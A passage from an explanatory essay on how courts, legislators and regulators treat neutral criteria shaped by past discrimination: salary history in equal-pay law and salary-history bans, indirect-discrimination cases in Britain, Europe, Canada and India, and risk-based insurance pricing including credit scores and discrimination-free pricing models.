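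Christen answered that old pay adds nothing to the employer's defence. If the man has more experience, the employer can rely on the experience itself. This seems right for facts on a CV, but less so for the stockbroker, whose results a new employer may be able to check only through old pay.

### Who has to prove that the old salary was fair

The best argument for the employer is in *Wernsing v. Department of Human Services*, decided in 2005 by the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Illinois department generally paid new staff at least what they had been earning, plus a raise if the pay scale allowed one. Jenny Wernsing's monthly pay rose from $1,925 to $2,478 when she joined, while Charles Bingaman, who did the same work, went from $3,399 to $3,739. Her raise was larger, but she still earned about two-thirds as much as he did.

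Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a former wage is something other than sex. In his view the Act lets judges decide only whether an employer's reason is sex, not whether it is a good one. He accepted that women earned less than men on average, but said that years spent raising children could explain some of the gap without any discrimination by employers. He added that markets "are impersonal and have no intent". Wernsing herself had blamed her low pay on having worked for a small nonprofit, an explanation that did not involve discrimination.

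Easterbrook conceded that if sex discrimination had lowered wages in the jobs from which the department recruited, using those wages "would indeed perpetuate discrimination" and break the law. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his reasoning, because the new employer would still be looking only at a number. But it means that he and the judges in *Rizo* agreed that an employer may not pass on a discriminatory wage. They disagreed about what to assume when nobody knows whether the old wage was discriminatory.

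Leslie Boyer's case produced a position between the two. In 2015 a veterans' hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, hired her as a pharmacist at $115,364, close to her old salary of $115,003. Six months later it hired a man who had earned $130,000 and paid him $126,223. The government conceded that the work was equal and defended the difference by citing past pay. In *Boyer v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears such claims against the government, held that past pay alone is no defence unless the employer proves that the old pay was not itself based on sex. Judge Timothy Dyk reasoned that if the man is also better qualified, his qualifications probably explain his higher old salary, and the employer may then rely on both. The full court declined to rehear the case. Four judges dissented from that order, *Boyer v. US* (2024), arguing that federal law had expressly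 allowed agencies to consider past pay for more than 50 years.

Applied to the workers at the start, who are equally skilled and now earn $44,000 and $55,000, the three main rules work as follows.

| Rule on past pay | Appeals courts | Does the woman win? |
|---|---|---|
| Justifies the gap unless she proves it was discriminatory | Seventh Circuit; Fourth Circuit | Only with evidence about the first employer |
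| Cannot justify the gap alone, but can count with other factors | Sixth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits; Federal Circuit | Yes, unless (in the Federal Circuit) the employer proves the old pay was fair |
| Never justifies the gap | Ninth Circuit | Yes |

The second and third rules can lead to different results if the man has, say, one more year of experience. Under the second, the employer might justify the whole $11,000 by citing both his experience and his old salary. Under the third, the employer would have to show that the extra year accounts for the whole $11,000. The Eighth Circuit looks at each case separately, and the judges in *Rizo* regarded the Fourth Circuit's statement on the point as a passing remark.

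The burden of proof matters because neither side is likely to have the first employer's payroll. A recruit doesn't usually know what her former colleagues earned, and her new employer knows even less, so whoever has to prove that the old salary was fair or unfair will often lose. If the employee bears the burden, she is left with the loss when the old wage was discriminatory, while an employer that bears it may have to pay for another firm's wrong, or when there was no wrong at all. The employer can avoid this by no longer using past salary and asking instead about the things it is supposed to measure.

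In *Lane v. Stericycle, Inc* (2025), the Seventh Circuit applied its rule on past pay. Stericycle, a waste company, created a new sales post in 2021. It moved seven men into the post on their existing salaries of $101,711 to $142,000, and promoted Cheryl Lane and Adrienne Hause into it, eventually paying each of them $98,000. The two women had no evidence that the men's old salaries resulted from discrimination, so the company won on that comparison. It did not win outright on the comparison with two other men, whom it had promoted with raises in October, because a jury could find that the women got their raises in December only after they complained. The court added that saying everyone received a raise does not explain why one man's raise took him to $110,990.

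Many courts elsewhere have declined to follow *Rizo*, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Developments in Equal Pay Litigation 2026* (2026). The Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement by July 2026. That month, Rub argued in *Textualism Canons Applied to Equal Pay Act “Factor Other Than Sex” Exception* (2026) that the Act's wording supports no bright-line rule.

### Bans on asking

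Legislators avoided the problem of proof by barring employers from asking about past pay. Massachusetts passed the first statewide salary-history ban in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Delaware, California, Oregon and New York City followed with their own laws. By May 2025, 22 states and 24 local governments had bans, according to Tunc (2025). Equitable Growth's *Disclosing salary history perpetuates past discrimination* reports that half of workers had told researchers their current employer learned their previous pay when they applied, so the bans could affect many people. Most bans still let applicants volunteer the figure.

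Because states introduced bans at different times, economists could compare changes in pay where a ban took effect with changes over the same period where none did. *Perpetuating Wage Inequality* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2021) made this comparison using a database of online job advertisements and the government's monthly household survey. In the published version, private-sector workers who changed jobs under a ban earned 4.0% more than comparable job changers elsewhere, measured against workers who stayed in their jobs. The gain was 6.2% for women and 5.8% for non-white workers. The estimate for non-white workers is probably less reliable than the others, since an earlier draft put it at 7.6%. Employers also advertised salaries more often, and the study found no change in how often people switched jobs.

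Sinha (2022), in *US Salary History Bans*, used the same kind of comparison and found that the gender pay gap narrowed by 2 percentage points, almost entirely because women's earnings rose. Workers' current pay also became a weaker predictor of their later pay, especially if they changed jobs. This second finding is the most direct evidence that the bans did what legislators intended, because it concerns the link between one salary and the next.

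Sran, Vetter and Walsh (2020) reached a much less encouraging result in *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps*, revised in March 2026. Wages rose for both men and women, but the gaps among new hires did not narrow, and the overall gender gap widened. Hiring and job switching fell, contrary to what Bessen and colleagues had found. If women lost more than men did of the raises that come with changing jobs, the overall gap could widen even though employers treated new recruits no worse than before.

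In all the studies, job changers earned more under the bans, which suggests that recruiters had been using old salaries to hold offers down. That practice affects anyone with a low salary, including men who had not faced discrimination, so ending it can raise everyone's pay without narrowing the gender gap. The evidence on whether the bans narrow that gap still conflicts, and there is less evidence on race. In *Boyer*, Judge Dyk treated the reported narrowing as confirmation that past pay can act as a proxy for sex. The results of Sran and colleagues weaken that inference, but his concern about underpaid women doesn't depend on it.

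### Applicants who volunteer their pay

A ban on asking about past pay may not hide much if well-paid applicants volunteer the information. Suppose five applicants earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and an employer assumes that anyone who doesn't disclose their pay earns the average, $60,000. The top two do better by disclosing theirs. The average of the other three is then $50,000, so the applicant earning $60,000 discloses too, and then the one earning $50,000. The employer can then work out that the remaining applicant earns $40,000.

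Sinha found that applicants volunteered their pay less often once employers were banned from asking, and that the fall was 2 points larger among women. Amanda Agan, Bo Cowgill and Laura Gee had recruiters evaluate applications for software engineering jobs, varying whether the applicant gave a past salary. Both men and women who did not disclose received lower offers, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Knowledge of Salary History Affects Wage Offers and Hiring*. An underpaid woman under a ban may therefore be at a disadvantage whether or not she discloses her salary. The experiment covered only one well-paid occupation, and its result may not apply to jobs where employers advertise a fixed wage and there is little to negotiate.

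### The European directive

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 bars employers from asking applicants about their current or past pay. Employers must also tell applicants the starting pay or pay range, in the advertisement or otherwise before the interview, which gives candidates something other than their last salary to bargain from. Both rules apply to public and private employers of every size. Like most of the American bans, the directive does not stop applicants from volunteering their current or past pay.

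The EU Pay Transparency Directive's general rule on pay is close to Christen's reading of the American Equal Pay Act. Employers must base their pay structures on objective criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and any other criteria must be relevant to the particular job. European judges already had case law on how far market forces can excuse unequal pay. Employers with at least 150 workers must report their gender pay gaps from June 2027. An employer must review its pay jointly with workers' representatives if a gap of 5% or more in any category of worker has no objective justification and the employer does not correct it within six months.

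Member states had until June 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Poland moved early on recruitment, and since December 2025 its employers have had to disclose pay to applicants and may not ask about their past earnings. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aimed for January 2027. Such delays matter most for applicants to private companies, who cannot rely on a directive without a national law. Once the deadline has passed, applicants to public bodies may be able to rely on a clear rule in the directive itself. On the Dutch timetable, a private employer in Amsterdam could keep asking applicants for their last salary through the end of 2026.

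## 1975 to 2021: Indirect discrimination in Britain, Europe, Canada and India

For decades before the Pay Transparency Directive, European judges had been ruling on what counts as an objective reason for unequal pay. Many of those rulings concerned indirect discrimination, an idea that British legislators had taken from American law.

### From *Griggs* to the British statutes

Britain's Race Relations Acts of 1965 and 1968 covered only direct discrimination. While the government was preparing a sex discrimination law, the Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, visited the United States and learned about *Griggs*, the ruling against Duke Power's diploma and test requirements. Parliament put the idea of indirect discrimination into the Sex Discrimination Act 1975 and repeated it in the Race Relations Act 1976.

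Under the 1975 Act, an employer that applied the same requirement to everyone still discriminated if a considerably smaller proportion of women than men could comply with it, unless the employer could justify the requirement on grounds unrelated to sex. The claimant also had to show that she herself lost out because she could not comply. The 1976 Act had the same rule for racial groups.

Chief Justice Burger had pointed to segregated schools to explain the exclusion of Black workers at Duke Power, but the British definition did not mention history. A woman did not have to show that anyone had wronged her in the past, and an employer could keep a requirement it could justify even if someone had wronged her. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 now covers sex, race and other characteristics in broader terms that came from European law. It applies to any "provision, criterion or practice" that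 puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

### The European test

Bilka, a German department store company, gave part-time workers a pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber von Hartz joined as a sales assistant in 1961 and went part-time in 1972, so she had no pension when she left in 1976. Most of the part-timers were women. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986), the European Court of Justice held that the rule broke the treaty's guarantee of equal pay unless Bilka had an objective reason for it. Bilka said it wanted fewer part-timers because they generally refused to work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The judges told the German court to decide whether the rule met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and was an appropriate and necessary way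 of meeting it.

EU directives later adopted a version of this test, and the Race Equality Directive of 2000 applied it to services, including loans, as well as to jobs. The table shows the steps for Bilka and for the lender in the worked example, whose rule excluded more of group B because employers had underpaid its members.

| Step | Bilka's pension rule | The lender's income rule |
|---|---|---|
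| A neutral rule | 15 years of full-time work | Income of at least $45,000 |
| A particular disadvantage for a protected group | Most part-timers are women | Approves 800 of 1,000 in group A, 500 of 1,000 in group B |
| A legitimate aim | Enough staff at unpopular hours | Avoiding losses on loans |
| Appropriate means | Only if the rule reduces part-time work | Yes: 95% repay above the line, 80% below it |
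| Necessary means | No, if a less harmful measure would work as well | No, if a less harmful measure would work as well |

The claimant has to establish the disadvantage, and the employer or lender then has to justify the rule. The lender is likely to have difficulty showing that its rule is necessary. No other variable predicts repayment better than income in the example, but the lender could change the terms of the loan. At an 80% repayment rate, with a loss of $10,000 on each default, it would break even by earning $2,500 on each repaid loan, if the higher price did not cause more defaults. A judge would have to decide whether a lender must offer loans that only break even. Mostly underpaid applicants would pay the higher price, so these loans would reduce the disadvantage without removing it.

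The German court also asked whether Bilka had to design its pension scheme to allow for the difficulties of workers with family responsibilities, and the European Court of Justice answered that it did not. Under *Bilka*, an employer must justify a rule that turns women's existing disadvantages into a lower pension, but it has no general duty to make up for those disadvantages.

### Speech therapists and market pay

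Pamela Enderby, a senior speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, earned £10,106 a year. Psychologists at a similar level earned £12,527 and pharmacists £14,106. Nearly all speech therapists were women, while most of the senior psychologists and pharmacists were men. In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority*, the European Court of Justice (1993) assumed that the jobs were of equal value and considered whether the employer had to explain the difference in pay.

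The health authority argued that each profession had negotiated its own pay without discrimination, and the first British tribunal accepted this. The appeal tribunal added that a shortage of pharmacists had played some part in the pay gap, and decided that this justified the whole gap. The European judges rejected both arguments. They held that an appreciable gap in reliable statistics was enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, and that separate negotiations were not a sufficient answer. A shortage could justify only the part of the gap that it explained. If the health service had needed to pay pharmacists £1,500 extra to fill its posts, for example, it would still have had to justify the other £2,500.

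Enderby therefore did not have to prove that anyone had undervalued speech therapy because women did it. But an employer that proved a shortage did not have to explain why the market paid one profession more than another. Even if employers elsewhere had long underpaid women's professions, the health service could still use the resulting market rates to justify part of the pay gap. In *Corning Glass*, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to let an employer rely on the fact that men would not work for women's wages. But Corning's men and women did the same job, while speech therapists cannot fill a hospital's vacancies for pharmacists.

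### An unexplained test gap and a chaplain's pay

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of White candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. If 80% of White candidates had passed, for instance, about 32% of minority candidates would have. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%, and nobody knew the cause.

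In the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), Lady Hale rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the claimants had to show why the test disadvantaged their group. Claimants have to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. The employer can still justify the test, or show that a particular candidate failed for another reason, such as not preparing or not turning up. According to the UKSC Blog's summary, the reason for a group's disadvantage need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

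The same judgment also dealt with a disadvantage whose cause the courts knew. Before 2002 the Prison Service employed only Christian chaplains on salaries and paid others by the session. Mr Naeem, an imam, joined the salaried staff in 2004 at the bottom of a long pay scale, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Indirect discrimination two Supreme Court rulings*. He was likely to earn less than Christian colleagues for years, because they had been able to start on the scale earlier. But the employment tribunal had found that the late start had an innocent reason, since there had been too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaried posts.

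The Court of Appeal thought this defeated the claim. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage. Naeem still lost, because the tribunal had been entitled to find the scale justified while the Prison Service was moving to a shorter one. An American court would probably have ended the case earlier by holding that section 703(h) protected the scale as a seniority system.

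Under the British approach, a Black applicant challenging a lender's income rule would not have to prove how much of the pay gap comes from discrimination by employers. She would have to show that the rule excludes a larger share of Black applicants and that it excluded her. The lender could not defend the rule by arguing that someone else had caused the gap, as Massachusetts did in *Feeney*. But proving that employers discriminated would not necessarily help her. If the lender justifies the rule, she loses whether the gap came from discrimination or from an innocent cause, such as her group being younger on average.

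Since January 2024, section 19A of the Equality Act has also let people outside the disadvantaged group sue if a rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. A White applicant on the same low income could therefore challenge a rule that disadvantages Black applicants, even if no employer had ever discriminated against him. The British test is wider than Hellman's principle, which applies only to rules that compound an earlier injustice.

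### Job-sharing in the Canadian police

Canadian judges give history a more definite role. In 1997 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police let officers share a full-time job. Most who did so were women with children, including Joanne Fraser and two colleagues. They later learned that they could not buy full pension credit for those years, although officers who had been suspended or had taken unpaid leave could. An officer who did no work for a year could therefore end up with more pension credit than one who worked half of every week.

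In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for six of the nine judges, held that this violated the equality guarantee in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. She applied a two-step test. The claimant must show that a law disproportionately affects a protected group, and then that it imposes a burden or denies a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or exacerbates disadvantage. The law professors Koshan and Watson Hamilton (2020) trace this wording to two pay equity cases from 2018. If the claimant succeeds, the government can still try to justify the law.

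The lower courts had said that the women chose to share jobs. Abella replied that they had misunderstood the law, since unequal treatment can be discriminatory even when it follows from a choice. Claimants also do not have to prove that the law created the social barriers that made it harmful. Evidence of earlier discrimination can help a claimant, because courts consider past disadvantage when they judge how much harm a rule does, but she does not need to prove a particular wrong. In this case, the government had no convincing reason for treating job-sharers worse than officers on unpaid leave.

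Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe dissented. They saw job-sharing as an attempt to help parents, and thought that a measure is not discriminatory merely because it fails to remove a disadvantage. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented separately, reasoning that the pension rule distinguished caregivers from other officers, not women from men. A lender could similarly argue that its rule distinguishes people by income, not race. The majority would answer that a rule about one characteristic can still mainly disadvantage people with another.

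Brown and Rowe wrote for the five-to-four majority in *R. v. Sharma* (2022), which made the test harder to meet. Cheyenne Sharma, an Indigenous woman, challenged a law that stopped judges from giving certain offenders a sentence outside prison. The majority held that she had to show that the law itself had created or contributed to a disproportionate effect on Indigenous offenders, and had not. It also held that a law does not perpetuate disadvantage if it merely leaves a group's situation unchanged. An income rule could still fail this stricter test if the claimant had evidence like that in the worked example, where the rule caused 300 refusals on top of the loss of pay. But the Charter binds governments, so a private lender would face a claim under human rights legislation instead.

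### Women officers in the Indian Army

The Indian Army began appointing women to a limited range of officer posts in 1992, but most could serve only on contracts of up to 14 years. Men on short contracts could compete for a permanent commission, which let them serve until retirement and draw a pension. The Delhi High Court ordered the government in 2010 to consider women for permanent commissions too, and India's Supreme Court upheld that order in February 2020.

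That September an army board considered permanent commissions for 615 women who had joined between 1992 and 2009. It marked each woman out of 100, mainly on annual reports by senior officers, and compared her with the lowest-scoring man from the corresponding intake who had won a permanent commission. Only 277 women initially received one. The officers who wrote the reports had known that the women could not hold permanent posts, and had usually left the space for recommending one blank. The women argued that their superiors had graded them casually because the grades hardly affected their careers.

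The board ignored everything the women had achieved after their fifth or tenth year, but it applied the medical standard to their health in 2020, when some were over 40. Men who had received permanent commissions at the usual time did not have to keep meeting that standard.

Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud held in *Lt. Col. Nitisha & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors* (2021) that the board's method indirectly discriminated against the women, even though nobody had planned to exclude them. He adopted the two steps from *Fraser* and added that an employer must show that its rule is necessary for successful job performance. He also quoted a South African judgment about people already harmed by "historic subordination" who "had their disadvantage entrenched or intensified" by neutral measures. This is close to what Hellman calls compounding an injustice.

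The Army argued that it had to compare the women with men because it granted only 250 permanent commissions a year. Chandrachud found that the Army had exceeded that limit in seven of the years from 1994 to 2010 and fallen short of it in the others. He ordered the Army to accept every woman who scored at least 60% and to judge her medical fitness as of her fifth or tenth year of service. As a result, 507 of the 615 won permanent commissions, and the other 108 could serve until they qualified for a pension.

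The women's records had both kinds of problem that Hellman distinguishes. Their grades were inaccurate if superiors had marked good officers down. Their training records were correct, but many women had taken fewer courses because the Army gave them little reason to take more. Chandrachud held that this was the result of "a discriminatory incentive structure" rather than a free choice.

A second group of women, who had joined between 2010 and 2012, tested how far this reasoning went. The Army had considered them alongside men at the normal time, but only 34.4% of the women in one intake and 27.3% in the next won permanent commissions. The Army pointed out that the board members had not seen the candidates' names. In the Supreme Court of India's *Lt. Col. Pooja Pal and others versus Union of India and others* (2026), Chief Justice Surya Kant replied that the officers who wrote the reports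 had known exactly whom they were grading. The Army allowed only a few top grades, and he concluded that superiors had kept those grades for men whose careers depended on them.

Small differences in grades mattered because the reports counted for 75 of the 100 marks. Superiors graded officers from 1 to 9, and the Army averaged the grades and converted them into marks. If the conversion was proportional, a 9 instead of an 8 in one of ten reports would have added about 0.8 marks, and some of the women had missed the cut-off by less than 0.5.

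The evidence about the grades themselves was less direct. A military tribunal had found that almost 99% of the women's overall grades were 8 or 9, and it took this as a sign that their superiors had been fair. Kant relied on the Army's grading system and its exclusion of women. He cited no figures for the men's grades, which would have been a better test. He rejected the women's argument that missing a course lowered their marks for courses, because the Army averaged the results of those an officer had taken. Missing a course could, however, affect the five marks that board members awarded at their discretion.

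The court ordered permanent commissions for the women still in service who had scored at least 60%, subject to medical and disciplinary checks, and pensions for those who had left. It also told the Army to review its grading for future intakes. It did not extend these remedies to women in the legal and education branches, who had been eligible for permanent commissions since 2010.

The *Fraser* test does not require proof of a past wrong, but in this case the remedy went only to women whose reports the old exclusion could have affected. The judges could identify these women by branch and year of joining. A lender with a list of incomes usually has no similar way to tell whose pay an employer has unlawfully held down.

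## 1978 to 2026: Insurance prices based on accurate risk

A driver with a 1% chance each year of a $10,000 accident has an expected loss of $100 a year. For a driver with a 2% chance, it is $200. Actuarial fairness is the view that people should pay for insurance in proportion to their expected loss, so the second driver should pay twice as much. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) calls this the traditional benchmark for insurance prices.

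Nobody knows an individual driver's chance of an accident, so an insurer sorts its customers into classes by factors such as age, car and address. It then charges each person roughly the average cost for their class. An accurate price therefore matches the class average, and some people in the class will always cost the insurer much less than they pay.

### Pensions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid its retired employees a monthly pension for life. Because women lived longer than men on average, the department required them to contribute 14.84% more than men for the same monthly pension. The contributions were deducted from their pay, so women took home less than men with the same salary.

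In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women live longer than men on average, but held that requiring women to make higher pension contributions violated Title VII. He reasoned that the Act protects individuals, so even "a true generalization about the class" does not justify treating one of its members worse. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women were paying for years of pension they would never collect.

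The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. Stevens replied that every group plan contains such subsidies, since healthy members help to pay for unhealthy ones and nobody thinks that unfair. He added that actuaries could also find differences in lifespan between races, and that Congress had ruled out pricing by race as well. Black Americans died younger on average, partly because of worse housing, work and medical care, so pricing by race would have lowered their pension contributions and raised their life insurance premiums.

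*Manhart* binds only employers, so it did not stop insurers from charging men and women different prices on the open market. No federal statute bans pricing by sex or race across all kinds of insurance. Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz surveyed state laws in *Understanding Insurance* (2014) and found that many states did not restrict even the use of race. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 ended sex-based prices in health insurance. California and only a handful of other states have barred sex-based prices in car insurance, according to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024).

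### Unisex premiums in Europe

The European Union went further with a 2004 directive that required insurers to stop charging men and women different premiums on new contracts after December 21, 2007. But the directive let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged it together with two individuals.

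In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union, which had also decided *Bilka*, struck down the exception. The judges reasoned that an exception with no end date could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. They did not dispute the statistics. Insurers had until December 21, 2012 to change their prices. According to JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011), the insurers' European federation protested that the price differences rested on solid evidence and warned that some groups would pay more.

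Both rulings concern direct discrimination, and neither forbids a neutral variable that differs between the sexes. In guidelines on the judgment, the European Commission (2011) let insurers keep factors that correlate with sex if they predict risk in their own right. An insurer can charge more for a powerful engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it cannot price car insurance by the driver's height or weight if these only serve to guess the driver's sex. A variable shaped by injustice can pass this test as easily as engine size, because the test is whether the variable predicts claims, not how people came to differ on it.

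### Women refused cover after abuse

In October 1993 a woman in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, applied to State Farm for health, life and mortgage disability insurance. She had told her doctor that her husband had attacked her. State Farm found this in her medical records and refused all three policies. Another insurer refused to sell her life insurance because of the same incident.

State Farm's spokeswoman said the company did not want to give a violent husband, who would usually be the beneficiary, a financial reason to kill his wife. The Los Angeles Times' *Activists Say Insurers Deny Coverage to Battered Women* reported that State Farm would insure a healthy woman who had moved away from her attacker. Other insurers described living with a violent man as a lifestyle choice, like skydiving.

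Fromson and Durborow's *Insurance Discrimination Against Victims of Domestic Violence* collects the surveys that followed. In 1994 congressional staff found that eight of the sixteen largest American insurers considered domestic violence when deciding whom to insure and at what price. In Pennsylvania in 1995, 74% of the life insurers that replied said they considered it for new applications. But only 26% of all respondents said yes to a more general question about the practice, so the surveys give at best a rough idea of how common it was.

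It is also unclear how accurate the insurers were. Fromson and Durborow point out that the industry produced no actuarial study of what abuse costs, and that companies that ignored abuse stayed in business. State Farm's offer to women who moved away was a poor match for the danger because, as Hellman notes, women who leave are especially likely to be killed.

Hellman (1997), in *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?*, used these women's case to test the idea of actuarial fairness itself. Even if the insurers had correctly estimated what an abused woman was likely to cost, whether she should bear that cost would be a separate question, because someone else's crime created it. Hellman later used the same example as the starting point for her general principle.

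An Oregon woman's case shows why a ban on asking about abuse would not have been enough. In 1994 her former husband broke into her home and set several fires. Allstate cancelled her policy, and other insurers refused her because of the arson, although he was in jail. The state's insurer of last resort quoted her eight times her old price. Her claims record was accurate, and insurers normally use such records to predict losses.

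The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state regulators, therefore applied its model law on property insurance to claims caused by abuse as well as to the fact of abuse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Abusing Discrimination* criticised the proposal, which would stop a property insurer from raising its rates as a victim's claims mounted. State legislatures mostly sided with the regulators. No state had such a law in 1994, but at least 30 did by mid-1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Domestic-Abuse Victims Want Help From Insurance Industry*, and 45 states and the District of Columbia did by 2019. All of these laws cover health insurance, but only 38 of the 45 states include life insurance and 28 include property insurance.

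Legislators could write these laws narrowly because a medical or police record often names the wrong, whereas a list of incomes doesn't.

### Competition and the case for pricing by risk

An insurer would have trouble ignoring a true risk factor if its competitors used it. Suppose a company with no running costs insures 500 people who each cost it $800 a year and 500 who each cost it $1,200, and charges everyone $1,000. A rival learns to tell the groups apart and offers the lower-cost customers $900. They leave, and the first company now collects $1,000 from people who cost it $1,200. It has to raise its price to $1,200 or close, and its remaining customers pay what they would have paid if it had used the factor from the start.

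A rule that binds every insurer prevents this, because the rival may not use the factor either. Low-risk customers can still give up insurance, but that is harder with car insurance, which nearly every state requires, than with life insurance. The pressure is also weaker when the high-risk group is small. If 2% of applicants cost $1,500 and the rest cost $500, the average is $520, and a rival that turned away the 2% could undercut the others by only $20. This may be why insurers that did not use abuse as a factor did not suffer for it.

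Competition explains why insurers price by risk, but *Premium Justice*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, argues that competition does not justify the practice. The article offers an argument from equality instead. In its example, Charles expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, David expects $3,500, and each would pay up to 25% more than his expected costs to avoid the uncertainty.

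| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
| Most he would pay | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected cost | $1,250 | $875 |

Insurance makes the two men better off by $2,125 in total whichever way the insurer sets the price. Since neither could pool his risk without the other, the article argues that they should share the gain as equally as possible, and pricing by risk comes closer to that. It argues that Charles should get help with his bad luck through taxes and public spending rather than through insurance prices.

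The article also argues against banning every risk factor that customers did not choose. Suppose poor families live in cheap houses beside a forest that often burns, and rich families have inherited mansions far from it. Such a ban would stop insurers from charging the poor more for the fire risk, but also from charging them less for their cheaper houses. A narrower rule could ban only pricing by fire risk, and the article accepts that rules like this are sometimes justified.

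This argument is a good reason not to treat every difference in premiums as an injury. It is less convincing when somebody has wronged the high-risk customer, because it concerns how to divide the gain from insurance and takes the expected costs as given. If an employer's negligence had caused Charles's illness, he would still pay $1,500 more than David as long as their expected costs were unchanged. Under the article's approach, his help would come from the government, which is reasonable if the government provides it.

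### Credit histories and car insurance

In the mid-1990s American insurers began to price car insurance partly by credit history. A credit-based insurance score summarises late payments, debts, bankruptcies and applications for new credit, as an ordinary credit score does, but insurers use it to predict claims. By 2007 every major car insurer used one. (Lenders' own use of credit scores raises further problems, which belong with credit models.)

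Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, whether the scores measured risk or stood in for race. The agency's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used policies from five companies with 27% of the market. The scores predicted the number and total cost of claims, both overall and within each racial group. Using them raised the average predicted cost by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered it by 1.6% for White customers and 4.9% for Asian customers.

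The commission then measured how much of the increase came from the scores acting as a proxy. It added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its statistical model, to remove any predictive power the scores had only because they were correlated with group membership. The increase fell from 10% to 8.9% for Black customers and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanic customers, so the proxy effect was 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points respectively. The staff also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims as well with smaller differences between groups.

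Insurers welcomed the report. An executive of their trade association said that scores stop low-risk customers from subsidising high-risk ones, in PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007). Consumer groups accused the commission of playing down its own findings on race. insideARM's *Minorities Have Lower Credit Scores* reports that Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented because she did not trust the data, which the insurers had supplied.

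Even if the data were sound, the 8.9% that remains for Black customers would show a real relation between credit history and claims, but would not show whether earlier injustice contributed to it. In considering possible reasons for the gap in scores, the commission compared the groups' scores after adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income. This adjustment cannot show how much of the gap comes from earlier injustice, because an employer who underpaid a Black worker also limited which neighbourhoods he could afford. The commission could not say why credit history predicts claims. Careful people may both pay bills on time and drive well, or people with little money may claim for small repairs that richer drivers pay for themselves. If the second explanation is right, a discriminatory pay cut could itself lead to more claims.

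Credit scores still strongly affect prices. In *Pricing Protection* (2024), the economists Joshua Blonz, Mallick Hossain and Joakim Weill found that American homeowners with low credit scores paid 24% more than those with high scores for identical cover. When Washington State temporarily banned the use of credit information, the link between scores and prices became much weaker. The paper did not measure how the extra cost varies by race.

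California, Hawaii and Massachusetts keep credit history out of car insurance prices, and Maryland keeps it out of home insurance prices. Colorado's 2021 law is broader. It covers insurers' use of outside data about consumers, including credit scores, education and occupation, and the models that use such data. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlate with race, sex or another protected trait and produce a disproportionately bad outcome for people with that trait that goes beyond a reasonable correlation with losses and costs. Since November 2023, Colorado's regulator has required life insurers to check their outside data and models for unfair discrimination and correct what they find. In October 2025 it extended these duties to private car insurance and health insurance.

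Colorado's law probably permits most of what the federal study found, because of the condition about losses. If a credit score raises Black drivers' premiums by no more than it raises their expected claims, the insurer can defend using it.

### A price without proxies

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, worked out how to remove a proxy effect from any pricing model. Write x for the facts an insurer may use, such as smoking, and d for a protected trait, such as sex. Let μ(x, d) be the expected cost of a customer with both. An insurer that simply ignores sex ends up charging

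μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x),

summed over the values of d. This is the average of the women's and men's costs, weighted by the share of women and men among people with the same x. If most smokers are women, the smokers' price is mainly the women's cost, so the insurer charges smokers partly for being female without ever recording anybody's sex. The discrimination-free price is

h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P\*(d).

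The weights P\*(d) are now the same for every x. An insurer can base them on the share of women among all its customers. The paper's invented health insurance example has 589 years of cover, 264 of them for women.

| | Women's claims per year | Men's claims per year | Price ignoring sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers (85% women) | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers (30% women) | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |

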